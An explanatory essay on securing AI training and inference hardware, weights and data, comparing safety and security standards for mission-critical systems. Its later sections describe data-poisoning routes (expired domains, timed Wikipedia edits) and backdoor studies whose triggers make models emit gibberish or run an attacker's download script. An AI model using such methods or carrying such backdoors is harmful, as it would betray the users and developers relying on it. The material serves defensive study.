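# Securing AI training and inference systems, and why mission-critical AI needs stricter security by design

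## Training and inference systems, what they hold, and who attacks them

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and developers run them on accelerators, which are processors built for that arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Securing an AI system means stopping people from stealing the model, corrupting it or shutting it down. Attackers can try to do so through the data, the processors, the software or the firmware (the low-level code that starts and controls hardware).

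The harm from tampering with a model depends on what the model is used for. Tampering with a film recommender gives viewers bad recommendations, but tampering with a car's driving model can kill people, which makes the driving system safety-critical. Engineers call a system mission-critical when its failure would keep an essential operation, such as processing payments, from achieving its purpose, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

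### One model from data to deployment

Most companies keep the details of training private. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly all of them for its language model Olmo 3, so Olmo 3 is a convenient example.

Training starts with collecting text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web crawls, scientific PDFs and other sources. The training mix drawn from it has about 6 trillion tokens. This stage uses ordinary servers and disks, running crawlers, file converters and tools that remove duplicates. The asset, or thing worth attacking, is the training data.

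Training the 32-billion-weight version then took about 9.5 days on 512 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, partly so that a run can resume after a crash. The team next did two parallel runs on more specialised data and merged the results. Training on long documents took about a day, and post-training took about nine days, with each stage run several times using different settings. By the end, the team had many copies of the weights to protect, at various stages of training.

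The whole effort took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, not counting any failed research. At two bytes each, the resulting weights take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Semiconductor Engineering's *AI/ML Workloads Need Extra Security* describes a typical data-centre board, on which an ordinary processor with its own flash storage and memory loads the models and controls the accelerators. Fast links connect the board to the network and sometimes directly to neighbouring boards. Firmware, drivers, an operating system and the training code run on this hardware. The assets also include unfinished weights, the code, and the cryptographic keys used to decrypt or authenticate everything else.

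At release, the developers package the weights and pass them on. The Olmo team published every checkpoint and dataset, so theft of the model isn't a concern, but someone could still replace the file that users download. The repository and any keys used to sign its contents therefore need protection. A company that sells access to a secret model has to guard against both theft and tampering. It usually runs the model in a data centre, on much the same hardware used for training, behind serving software that takes requests from many customers at once. The customers' inputs and the model's outputs also need protection, and some of those inputs will be medical records or unreleased source code.

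*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model trained on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. NVIDIA built it on an earlier model, Cosmos-Reason, whose training data included reasoning traces from another company's model, DeepSeek-R1. In the car, the model uses images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion to plan a path for the next six seconds. In road tests, the delay was 99 milliseconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) divides the work of a model in the same line into preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing. The actions are steering and acceleration.

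Unlike a data centre, which has guards and locked doors, a car that runs AI models is parked in the street with the model weights, camera images and cryptographic keys inside it. It also accepts new models over a network. Neustadter argued in *Why AI Needs Security* (2018) that such updates must come only from authorised sources and go only to authorised devices.

### What has to stay true, and the tools for it

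Security engineers classify failures as breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) applies all three categories to AI accelerators.

Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something. It fails when a competitor copies a company's weights and runs them on its own processors. Integrity means nobody has altered the data or the computation without authority. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that reduced a network to random guessing by flipping 10 to 20 bits in its weights, chosen by calculating which ones mattered most. Availability means the system answers when someone needs it. A driving model that stalls for two seconds has failed on availability even if its eventual answer is correct.

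Data needs protection in three states. Model weights, for example, are at rest when stored on a disk, in transit while they cross a network or the link between memory and processor, and in use while the accelerator is multiplying by them.

Three cryptographic tools recur in this subject. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore hash a dataset on arrival and again before training to check whether it has changed. An attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded fingerprint can defeat this check.

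A digital signature shows who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can forge it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises developers to sign original datasets and anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision. It also recommends signature standards that resist quantum computers. If someone poisoned the data before it was signed, the signature will still be valid.

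Encryption scrambles data so that only a key holder can recover it. It works well for data at rest and in transit, but it does not by itself reveal tampering. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that security experts generally regard encryption without integrity protection as a risk, although some people accept that risk to save the cost. Data in use is harder to protect, because a processor ordinarily has to decrypt a model's weights before it can calculate with them. The main protection for data in use is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter.

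Encrypting the weights shifts much of the problem to protecting the keys, because a thief who has both the key and the encrypted weights can decrypt them. Designers try to keep keys inside a root of trust, the small part of a chip on which every later security check depends. The root of trust can also support attestation, a signed report of which device and software are running.

### Where the attackers stand

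It helps to ask what an attacker can already reach.

A remote user who can only send inputs and read outputs can still commit some kinds of theft. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies a model's behaviour without access to its weight file, so encrypting the file doesn't prevent it. Remote users can also threaten availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, includes "energy-latency" attacks, which require only the ability to query the model.

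A co-tenant is another customer who rents part of the same machine. Cloud providers share hardware to cut costs and rely on software to keep customers' jobs apart, but one tenant's program can still starve the others of computing time. Tenants who share a chip can also interfere with each other electrically. Lee and colleagues report experiments on reconfigurable cloud chips in which a malicious circuit disturbed the power supply of a neighbouring customer's AI accelerator and made it compute wrong results.

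An insider or malicious operator, such as an engineer, an administrator or the cloud company itself, has legitimate access to the system. The obvious target is the ordinary processor that feeds the accelerators, because whoever controls its operating system may be able to read the data without attacking the accelerators. Insiders can also reveal what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats a laboratory's know-how as an asset alongside the weights, and one that is harder to protect because it is scattered across code, documents and people's heads and can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

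A malicious supplier compromises a product before delivering it. Someone in the chip supply chain can add a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that can pass normal factory tests because it stays dormant until a rare trigger. Data and models also have supply chains. Anyone relying on Alpamayo-R1 also relies on Cosmos-Reason and, indirectly, on DeepSeek-R1.

Finally, some attackers have physical access to the machine. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and for longer when cold. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers used this to reconstruct a working copy of the model from a commercial AI accelerator for small devices. The researchers needed to know the storage format, which can be public. In the case of a car, the attacker may be the lawful owner of the hardware.

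An attacker's position is separate from skill and money, although a rich attacker can often buy a better position, for instance by bribing an insider. The standard study of weight theft, written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND in 2024, counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, explains that the study rates them against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists some of the study's nine categories of attack, including stolen credentials, physical entry, supply chains and human weaknesses such as susceptibility to bribes.

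The table below sets the stages against the positions and names what needs protection in each case.

| Stage | Remote user | Co-tenant | Insider or operator | Supplier | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages and user feedback that enter the training data | Datasets on shared storage | Stored data, against quiet edits | Third-party datasets | Disks and recording equipment |
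| Training and checkpoints | Little direct exposure | Isolation between jobs | Checkpoints, code, keys, know-how | Base models, code libraries, firmware, chips | Servers, memory, cables |
| Release | Download sites and publishing accounts | Shared machines that package the model | Signing keys; the final weights, against substitution | Packaging tools | Devices that hold signing keys |
| Deployment in a data centre | The model's behaviour, against copying, deception and overload | Weights, inputs and outputs on shared chips | Weights and user inputs, including while in use | Serving software, firmware, chips | Memory and discarded drives |
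| Deployment in a car | Network connection and update channel | Other programs on the same computer | Update servers and their signing keys | Sensors, chips, base models | Weights, keys, memory, cameras |

### Are AI chips a special case?

Some engineers think AI hardware raises no new security problems. Jim Montgomery of the security company TXOne told Semiconductor Engineering, in an article from around 2024, that "there really is not a unique security concern for AI chips." He granted that the chips' computing power might attract people who want to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's machine, but he did not consider that a property of the chip.

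In the same article, Scott Best of Rambus, which sells security designs for chips, stressed the value of the weights, because a rival who gets them can install them in its own processor and immediately reproduce the product's function. Borza said that buyers judge AI systems by how quickly data moves to and from memory, and that encryption slows this by adding a few clock cycles to each of a great many accesses. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA said that AI depends on its data, so an attacker could, for example, feed a car's AI false information about speed limits.

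These pressures are real, but comments from two of the three speakers suggest they are not unique. Borza said every chip designer works within the same trade-off. Best compared protecting weights on small devices to protecting the configuration files of reprogrammable chips, which manufacturers have long secured with encryption and authentication.

Lee and colleagues offer better, though mixed, evidence. They find that AI accelerators are often harder to attack than other chips. The sequence of operations is mostly fixed in advance, so timing reveals little about individual values. Many calculations run at once, which makes each one harder to distinguish in measurements of the chip's power use. Stealing a model requires recovering every weight, far more data than the 128 or 256 bits of an encryption key. Random errors that would ruin an encryption key often barely affect a neural network.

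Yet the same regularity lets someone who watches memory traffic find the boundaries between the network's layers, and from those infer the model's design. A few carefully chosen errors do far more harm than random ones. Errors also last longer in inference, where the weights stay fixed and a flipped bit can affect every later request, than in training, which keeps updating the weights and can often recover.

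On balance, Montgomery looks right that the kinds of attack are mostly familiar. But the workload changes which attacks are worthwhile and how much delay a defence can add, so protections designed for other chips need to be measured again on AI workloads before anyone relies on them. Such measurements are hard to get. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues found no comprehensive, standardised way to check accelerators for security flaws. They also found that most research had concentrated on GPUs and a few other popular designs.

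Harrison's phantom speed limits are a different problem, because a malicious input can fool a model even on perfectly secure hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. The model's answer is wrong in such cases even though its weights match their hash and the processor computes correctly. Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, without the kind of proof that cryptographers can sometimes give. The designer of a driving system therefore has to assume that some of these inputs will fool the model.

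## Setting the level of protection from the consequences of failure

Since no system can resist every attack, somebody has to decide how much protection is enough. For most products, a company spends on security until the next improvement would cost more than the losses it would prevent. That works badly when a failure can kill people, partly because the people at risk didn't choose the budget. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and chemical plants instead work out what the worst credible failure would do, then require stronger protections, and stronger evidence that they work, when the consequences would be worse.

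*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. It treats recovering from a fault as a separate requirement from withstanding one, because physical actions are typically irreversible. A collision, for example, can't be undone the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

There may also be no time for a person to step in. Feng and colleagues point out that the physics of a moving machine can amplify an error before anything corrects it. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so if its driver takes a second and a half to notice a bad steering command and react, the car has already gone about 42 metres.

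A worn part fails in one car at a time, but a flaw in shared software is present in every car in the fleet that runs it. An attacker who controls the manufacturer's update channel can reach all those cars on the same day.

Finally, an attacker can choose when to cause a failure. Many random faults do little harm because they happen on an empty road or in a car park, but an attacker can wait for heavy traffic and rain, or for the week when a plant's backup system is down for maintenance.

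Irreversible harm and lack of time are also problems in accidents, and safety engineers have dealt with both for decades. But attacks on whole fleets and attacks timed for the worst moment break assumptions behind the usual safety calculations.

### Why figures for random faults do not cover attacks

Engineers traditionally use "safety" for protection against random faults and unintended interactions, and "security" for protection against deliberate acts. Feng and colleagues argue that the two converge in machines that act on the world. A laser aimed at a car's lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light, can cause the same perception failure as a chance reflection. The consequences may be the same even though the two events have different probabilities.

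Suppose a brake controller has two independent channels, either of which can stop the car, and each fails at random with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

or once in 10 billion hours. That is more than a million years of continuous running, from two fairly ordinary parts.

The result depends on someone repairing a failed channel within the hour. If mechanics check the channels only once a year, a dead channel can go unnoticed for months, and a double failure occurs about once in a million hours instead. The result also depends on the channels failing independently. A shared power supply or design mistake can disable both, so safety engineers assume that some fraction of failures will be common to both channels. If that fraction is 1%, these shared failures occur once in 10 million hours, a thousand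 times the rate calculated by multiplication.

A stolen signing key removes the channels' independence if both accept any software that carries the manufacturer's signature, because the thief can load bad software into both. The chance of losing both channels together is then at least the chance that someone steals the key and uses it this way, however reliable each channel is. Adding a third channel that trusts the same key wouldn't lower that minimum.

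ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets its strictest class a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. If attackers had, as an illustration, a 1% chance each year of compromising a car's driving computer, the hourly chance would be about 1.14 in a million (0.01 ÷ 8,760 hours), or about 114 times the target.

The comparison is rough. Most cars spend most of the year parked, and if the 1% falls entirely within 365 hours of driving, the rate is about 2,700 times the target. But an intruder may do nothing dangerous, and if only one compromise in 114 led to dangerous behaviour, the rate in the original calculation would equal the target. Changing only the assumed yearly chance in that calculation, from 1% to 0.1%, would still give a rate 11 times the target.

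An hourly rate also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. A million cars that each drove 365 hours a year at exactly the target rate would have three or four dangerous hardware failures a year, in different places. If those cars all trust one signing key, and thieves have a 1% chance per year of getting it, an average of 10,000 cars a year are exposed over the long run. But that average comes from about 99 years in 100 when no cars are exposed and one when all million are exposed together.

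### Triton and later attacks on industrial controllers

Attackers have already targeted equipment whose only purpose is safety. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers shut down a process when readings such as pressure or temperature leave the safe range. Each has three main processors that run the same program and vote on the result, which protects well against a random failure in any one of them.

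FireEye, the security company that investigated, named the malware Triton. It could read and rewrite the controllers' programs through the same protocol that engineers used. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the programming position. The intruders were exposed when a check comparing the program code on the redundant processors failed and the controllers shut the process down. FireEye concluded that the shutdown was probably accidental and that the attackers had been working towards physical damage. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute.

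The redundancy helped because the comparison between processors exposed the tampering. The detection depended on an error by the attackers, and the plant's owner couldn't have counted on another one.

More recently, attackers have reached physical equipment through weak everyday security. In April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, for about four hours. The extra water did no damage, and Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. In December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found that the attackers had corrupted the firmware of controllers at the wind and solar sites. This cut the grid operators' remote connection to the sites, which kept generating power.

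None of these attacks involved an AI model, so they are evidence of what attackers want and can reach, not of how AI fails. Three incidents are also too few to estimate the yearly probability of such an attack.

### Why an attack rate is hard to measure

Hardware engineers estimate failure rates by running thousands of identical parts and recording how many fail. They can reasonably expect next year's parts to behave like this year's. Past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones because attackers adapt to what they find. When a flaw is repaired, they look elsewhere, and a newly published flaw can turn a system that attackers had ignored into an easy target overnight. Islam and colleagues describe existing protections for AI hardware as fixes for particular known attacks, with little systematic guarantee against methods discovered after the product ships.

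Counting known attacks underestimates how many occur. Nevo and colleagues note that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimating an attack's price doesn't solve the problem either, because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for far less than they cost to develop.

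The population of capable attackers is changing too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Even a well-measured rate from 2024 would describe a different set of attackers.

Surveys are no substitute for an estimate specific to the system. Islam and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which 32% of companies reported a security breach related to their AI projects in the previous two years. That is roughly an 18% chance per year, far above the 1% assumed earlier. But a breach "related to AI" could be almost anything, so a car maker can learn very little from the figure about the risk to its brake controllers.

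The calculation is more useful when it starts from the target. Keeping the chance that a driving computer is compromised below 1 in 100 million per hour means keeping it below about 1 in 11,400 per year. Showing that with 95% confidence from experience alone would take around 34,000 system-years without a compromise, and the attackers would have to stay the same throughout. No manufacturer can collect such evidence before a launch, so a claim of adequate security has to rest on the design and on attempts to break it.

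Experts can give more useful estimates of how likely a certain kind of attacker is to succeed if they try. Nevo and colleagues scored this likelihood from 1 to 5 for each method of stealing weights, assuming a single operation against an average technology company. The score doesn't account for how many attackers will try. If an operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. The experts also agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers who could do the most harm.

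### Three scales for three kinds of threat

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (exposure, E1 to E4), and for how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). They add the three numbers to find the hazard's class. The maximum total of 10 means Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, and each point less lowers the class by one step, down to ASIL A at 7. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. The standard's numerical targets cover only random hardware faults. For systematic faults, such as programming mistakes, it prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter as the class rises.

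An attacker can choose when to act, which makes the exposure rating misleading for security. A potentially fatal, uncontrollable hazard that arises only in very rare driving conditions scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, and so falls from class D to class A. This reduction makes sense for random faults, which seldom coincide with rare conditions, but not for an attacker who can wait for those conditions or create them. An engineer who reuses the safety rating to decide how much security a function needs should therefore remove the reduction for rare exposure.

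IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels according to the threat a system must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and generic skills. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems, and level 4 adds extended resources and high motivation. Engineers divide a plant into zones and can give each its own level, so the safety controllers can have stronger protection than the office printers. The standards also distinguish between the target level a zone needs, the capability level its components could provide if correctly configured, and the achieved level it actually has.

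Nevo and colleagues' five levels for AI developers also use the abbreviation SL, which invites confusion, since an industrial SL 4 and an AI developer's SL4 are unrelated. Their scale concerns the theft of model weights:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups, which can each run more than 100 a year.
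- SL5 should plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The recommended measures include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest ones.

| | ISO 26262 | IEC 62443 | RAND levels |
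|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Quality management, then A to D | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| What sets the grade | Severity, exposure and controllability of a hazard | The attacker's means, resources, skill and motivation | The attacker's resources and capabilities |
| Threat | Random and systematic faults | Intrusion into industrial control systems | Theft of model weights |
| Numerical target | Under 1 in 100 million per hour for class D, random hardware faults only | None | None |
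| Main gap for a safety-critical AI system | Deliberate attacks | Faults without an attacker | Tampering and loss of service |

A model that drives a car needs something from each column. ISO 26262 provides the method for judging the consequences of failure, and IEC 62443 provides a way to choose which attackers to plan for. The RAND levels matter if the weights are secret. Nevo and colleagues explicitly exclude integrity and availability from their scope, so a high RAND level does not show that a model is safe to put in control of a car.

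### How far AI developers say they have reached

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Since then, developers have mostly described their target security levels and said much less about the levels they have achieved, a distinction borrowed from industrial security.

Anthropic is relatively specific about which attackers it defends against. In May 2025 it activated protections called ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes these as protecting weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The measures include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which slow down the theft of a multi-terabyte file, and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. Anthropic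 excludes state attackers who use novel methods and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It adds that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Nevo and colleagues include insiders in their definition of SL3, so Anthropic's protections fall somewhat short of that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher target. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can automate the work of large research teams, among other thresholds, but doesn't commit the company to reaching that level if competitors do not. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says such automation could plausibly arrive as soon as early 2027, before the July 2027 target date for a broad hardening of the company's internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built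 prototypes of isolated research environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels based on what a model can do. For models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends "2+", meaning SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. The company says its own security may often exceed these minimums, but does not say what level it has reached. It may also accept less than the recommended level, for example if its protections match those that others apply to similar models.

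The non-profit SL5 Task Force has started drafting a standard for the top level, SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Their draft concentrates on items with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, and they report that current commercial accelerators do not yet meet SL5 requirements.

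Ordinary lapses continue in the meantime. While developing its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these posed no significant safety risk with that model, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. This exposed Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip.

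### Objections to a higher bar

Stricter security can reduce performance, productivity and innovation. Scott Best of Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering about a way to hide a model's real calculations among deliberately incorrect ones, so that someone measuring the chip's power supply learns less, but he conceded that it takes time and power and reduces performance. Nevo and colleagues expect SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft would require large transfers between the most protected areas to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Google DeepMind recommends no more than "2+" for models that are good at cyberattacks, partly because stricter security would hold back innovation, which matters because defenders could use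 AI too.

This argument works against applying the highest level of protection everywhere, but it is weak where failure kills people. Grading systems by the consequences of failure is meant to direct money to protecting a brake controller rather than a film recommender. Delaying protection can also make it more expensive or impossible. Thiergart and colleagues point out that hardware security features take years to develop, and that a customer can't influence a chip's design retroactively.

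A better objection is that protections can themselves fail. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, with no attacker involved, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The security software was itself a shared weakness that could disable a whole fleet. Similarly, if a braking system meets the target of 1 failure in 100 million hours, and its designers add a check that wrongly blocks the brakes once in 10 million hours, the combined failure rate is 11 times the target.

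The objection is strongest against measures that add code. Many of the measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend from SL3 upwards instead reduce the number of people with access, programs that handle the weights, and connections. A smaller system gives attackers less to exploit and usually has fewer parts that can fail. Any check that remains in the path of a safety function has to meet the same reliability target as the function.

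The hardest conflict arises when a security check works correctly but blocks an action that would have prevented harm. A controller might reject a genuine emergency-stop command because its cryptographic signature arrived damaged, or an operator might forget a password while pressure rises in a tank. At SL5, Nevo and colleagues put security well ahead of availability, even forbidding staff to connect an outside device to an isolated network to fix a critical fault. That may be sensible for a system that stores model weights, where an interruption costs money, but in a moving car an interruption can cause an accident.

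Systems can't all accept stop commands without a check, because an attacker could then halt cars in the fast lane. The controllers at the Saudi plant could go to a safe state when the program check failed, but a car at speed or an aircraft in flight has to keep working after a failed check, at least in reduced form. Designers therefore have to use threat analysis to decide, for each function, whether obeying a false command would be worse than refusing a genuine one.

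## Protecting training data, code and checkpoints

Protection starts before training, whatever level of security a developer aims for. A model learns from its training data, so an attacker who changes the data can change the model without accessing the weights. Ordinary tests of the finished model may not reveal the change.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means putting material into a training set to make the resulting model misbehave. Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this effect and finds that models get steadily worse at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their training data rises. A developer has a fair chance of noticing this decline because the model does badly on ordinary tests.

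A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then it does something the attacker chose. A driving model with a backdoor might recognise every stop sign except those with a small yellow sticker.

If a developer collects training data from the web, an attacker can poison it without breaking into anything. The NSA guidance on data security describes two cheap methods. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. About $1,000 is often enough to poison such a dataset, and in one case $60 was enough. The second method targets Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, so that the edits are still there when it happens. By one estimate, attackers could poison up to 6.5%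 of Wikipedia this way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, planting text in public comment sections, and estimates how much of that text would survive the crawling and filtering that come before training.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For Olmo 3, with its 6 trillion tokens, that would mean planting 6 billion tokens, which few attackers could manage.

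In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest read 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

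The backdoor made a model write gibberish. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

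The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while output without the trigger stayed normal. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on both despite this roughly 22-fold difference, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training text.

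Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

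That result casts doubt on one piece of the NSA guidance, which suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. In the language-switching experiment, training on clean text after the poisoned text did weaken the backdoor, but only slowly.

The study tested a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish, which the team chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main problem is getting a chosen page into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer.

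### Backdoors that survive post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that issues commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's website, where the attacker could change it at any time.

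In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily turn up in a user's own request. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command in about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, those figures fell to 1.8% and 10.5%. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake note about a software fix, worked far better than fake transcripts of an agent following it.

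The attack failed with only 250 documents in all five set-ups that Hu and colleagues tried. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. The failures mean that 250 isn't a general threshold, but they don't contradict the earlier study, which tested a simpler behaviour and stopped before post-training.

It is also unclear whether any fixed number of documents is enough for this kind of attack. With the punctuation trigger and 50,000 documents, a model with 1.7 billion weights produced the command on 20.8% of requests, but a larger model trained on more clean text did so on only 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, though, and results from repeated runs at the 0.1% rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

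The evidence on model size is mixed too. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poisoned data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that their simpler backdoor worked about equally well at every size they tested. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so developers cannot infer a safe number of poisoned documents from either study.

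### What the available checks can find

Signing a dataset wouldn't have stopped any of these attacks, because the data was poisoned before anyone could sign it. Developers therefore also check the data for harmful content, though each method of checking misses certain kinds.

Filters remove suspicious documents before training. They should work well against pages of random tokens, which look nothing like normal writing. If a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000. Poison written as ordinary prose is harder to catch. A filter could look for commands that download and run a script, but many legitimate installation guides contain them. The NSA guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

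Held-out tests, which use examples kept out of training, can reveal a general loss of quality, but they provide little evidence about a backdoor unless the examples happen to include its trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models made by Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of clean requests.

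Testers can also search for the trigger itself, but trying every possibility is impractical. Those models used a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which gives 3.5 quadrillion combinations of just three tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 110 years. Researchers with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a suspected bad output, but they have to guess the output first. Even someone who knew the punctuation trigger would need to try it once on each of about 165 different requests for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

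Passing all three checks is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the deployed agent can do, for instance by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

### Recording and controlling the inputs

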